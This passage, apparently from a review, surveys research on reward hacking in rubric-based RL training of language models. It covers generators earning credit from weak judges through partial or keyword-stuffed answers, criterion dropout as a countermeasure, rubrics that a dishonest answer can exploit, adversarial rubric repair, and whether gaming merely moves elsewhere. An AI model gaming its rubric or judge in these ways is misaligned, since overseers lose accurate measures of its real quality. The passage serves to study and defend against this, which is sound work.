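Mahmoud and colleagues tested how much gaming a stronger judge would prevent. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). At regular intervals, they calculated the weighted share of criteria for which the generator had just started to earn credit but which all three judges on their panel rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and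 28% and did not trend upwards.

The weak judge often gave credit to answers that met only part of a criterion or merely touched on the right topic. Keyword stuffing exploits the second mistake, though these answers were about medicine and science rather than creative writing.

Even training with the strong judge didn't improve the answers overall. When the panel compared medical answers, it preferred the trained model's on 85.8% of the prompts if it used the rubric, but the untrained model's on 78.4% if it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

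The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded adding things. Criteria for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, made up 90.2% of the total weight, and criteria for being correct or leaving something out made up only 8.6%. The researchers call the evidence for this explanation correlational because they didn't retrain with a different balance.

Rubrics for poems may have a different balance, but a designer could easily make the same mistake. A rubric that gives points for rain, a seasonal image and a melancholy mood cannot deduct points for too many gloomy words. Adding the criterion "does not name the emotion directly" would penalise the grey grief haiku, but would also penalise Tennyson's "Tears, Idle Tears".

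### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues left the rubric unchanged but ignored a random share of its criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three. They scored every answer in a GRPO group on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison within the group was fair.

On average, dropping criteria shrinks every advantage by the same factor, and dividing by the standard deviation largely undoes this, so any benefit must come from the added randomness. Suppose one haiku leads its group by four points on a single criterion, and another leads by one point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average two points, but the first has a standard deviation of two and the second has a standard deviation of one. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore gets a noisier signal than a broad improvement. The researchers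 offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

The table gives Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores for the 8B model on questions from outside the training data.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best score | Medicine, average over steps 400–600 | Science, best score | Science, average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
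| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell by 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and by 16.4 with half the criteria dropped. Stopping the full-rubric run at its peak would have given a higher score than either dropout run averaged over steps 400 to 600. The method is therefore most useful to someone without a good held-out measure to show when to stop the run.

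Dropout rates between 30% and 50% worked best overall, and at 60% the medical score was slightly worse than with no dropout. The opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers, also did worse than the full rubric (27.0 against 28.2 in medicine). The researchers suspect this weighting concentrated training on the criteria the generator was learning to game.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If a rubric rewards sadness under three different wordings, dropping each criterion independently with 50% probability removes all three only one time in eight. Dropping similar criteria as a block removes them together half the time, and this change raised the held-out scores further.

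None of these tests involved fiction, where some criteria are essential to the request. If the syllable-count criterion is dropped, a free-verse poem can get full marks as a haiku on that step. Designers of poetry rubrics might therefore want to exempt criteria about form from dropout.

### Attacking the rubric before training

Language models now write many of the rubrics used in training, and those rubrics can contain mistakes. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions that a given set of documents can't answer. In one case, the question required a precise probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the documents reported no trials of it for prevention. A model wrote a rubric that gave full credit for "0.0%" on prevention, treating the lack of trials as proof that the drug didn't work. An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100, and an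 honest one scored 36.

The researchers tested rubrics from eleven models on 150 such questions. They counted a rubric as exploited if a dishonest answer scored at least as high as an honest one. This happened on 8% to 26% of the questions, depending on the model. On 45 questions chosen for their difficulty, the rates were 36% to 98%. Telling three of the models to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered their rates on the difficult set, but only to 22%, 36% and 49%.

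The exact rates are uncertain because another language model decided which answers were dishonest. For one set of 45 rubrics and answers, changing only that model moved the rate from 33% to 76%. The attacker could also read the rubric, which a generator in training usually can't. Stories also have no set of documents to check them against. The useful finding for fiction is that a rubric can contain a wrong assumption that better grading won't fix. For example, a rubric might wrongly equate literary quality with unusual imagery.

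*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar attack to repair rubrics before training starts. One model tries to write an answer that gets full marks despite a serious fault. If the answer gets full marks and a separate judge confirms the fault, another model revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the valid criteria are intact. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

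In tests covering chat, knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and safety, the repaired rubrics gave the better of two answers the higher score 77.09% of the time, compared with 73.97% for the best competing method and 70.11% for rubrics straight from a language model. Accuracy was only 71.69% when the attacker described possible faults instead of writing out the bad answers.

The researchers then trained three small models on 2,000 chat requests, and the repaired rubrics produced the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. For one of the models, a rival method led slightly on ordinary win rates but fell behind after a correction for length or style. The researchers call this indirect evidence of less gaming, which is fair because they compared finished models and didn't track a training score against a held-out score.

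The same procedure could be used on a haiku rubric. An attacker would probably find the grey grief poem within a round or two. Subtler faults would be harder to confirm reliably, because the judge may give ornate prose scores as high as the scorer does.

### Whether gaming always moves elsewhere

Pang and colleagues' comparison with whack-a-mole suggests that every repair just moves the gaming to another feature. There is some evidence for this. After Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model for counselling, it failed again, mostly through new faults. *CARE* (2026) assumes that new tricks will keep emerging, so it recommends rewriting flawed criteria and adding missing ones throughout training.

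But new tricks could appear after each repair while the total damage still falls. The runs by Mahmoud and colleagues are a good test of this because the team measured both the types of error and the overall quality. The strong judge gave about a seventh as many wrong credits as the weak one, and the mix of error types was nearly the same, so there is no sign that one type grew to replace another. Judges without a rubric also found a smaller decline in overall quality with the strong judge. On a seven-point scale, the decline was 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine and 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. If the gaming had only moved to other tricks, these judges should have found about as much damage as with the weak judge.

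The advantage of dropping criteria also lasted through two full passes over the training data, though each condition was run only once. In fiction, the evolving penalties that Baldo and colleagues tested also still showed a gain at the end of training, but the same model wrote the penalties and did the grading. The strong form of the pessimistic view is therefore probably wrong for medical and scientific answers, but the evidence against it is thinner for stories.

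In fiction, a generator could also shift to gaming the scorer by reusing a plot across different requests, which these measurements would miss. Yang, Guo and colleagues found that dropping criteria kept the generator's choice of words more varied, with an average entropy of 0.347 in science compared with 0.295 for the full rubric. But stories can use very different words and still share a setting, such as a galactic empire.
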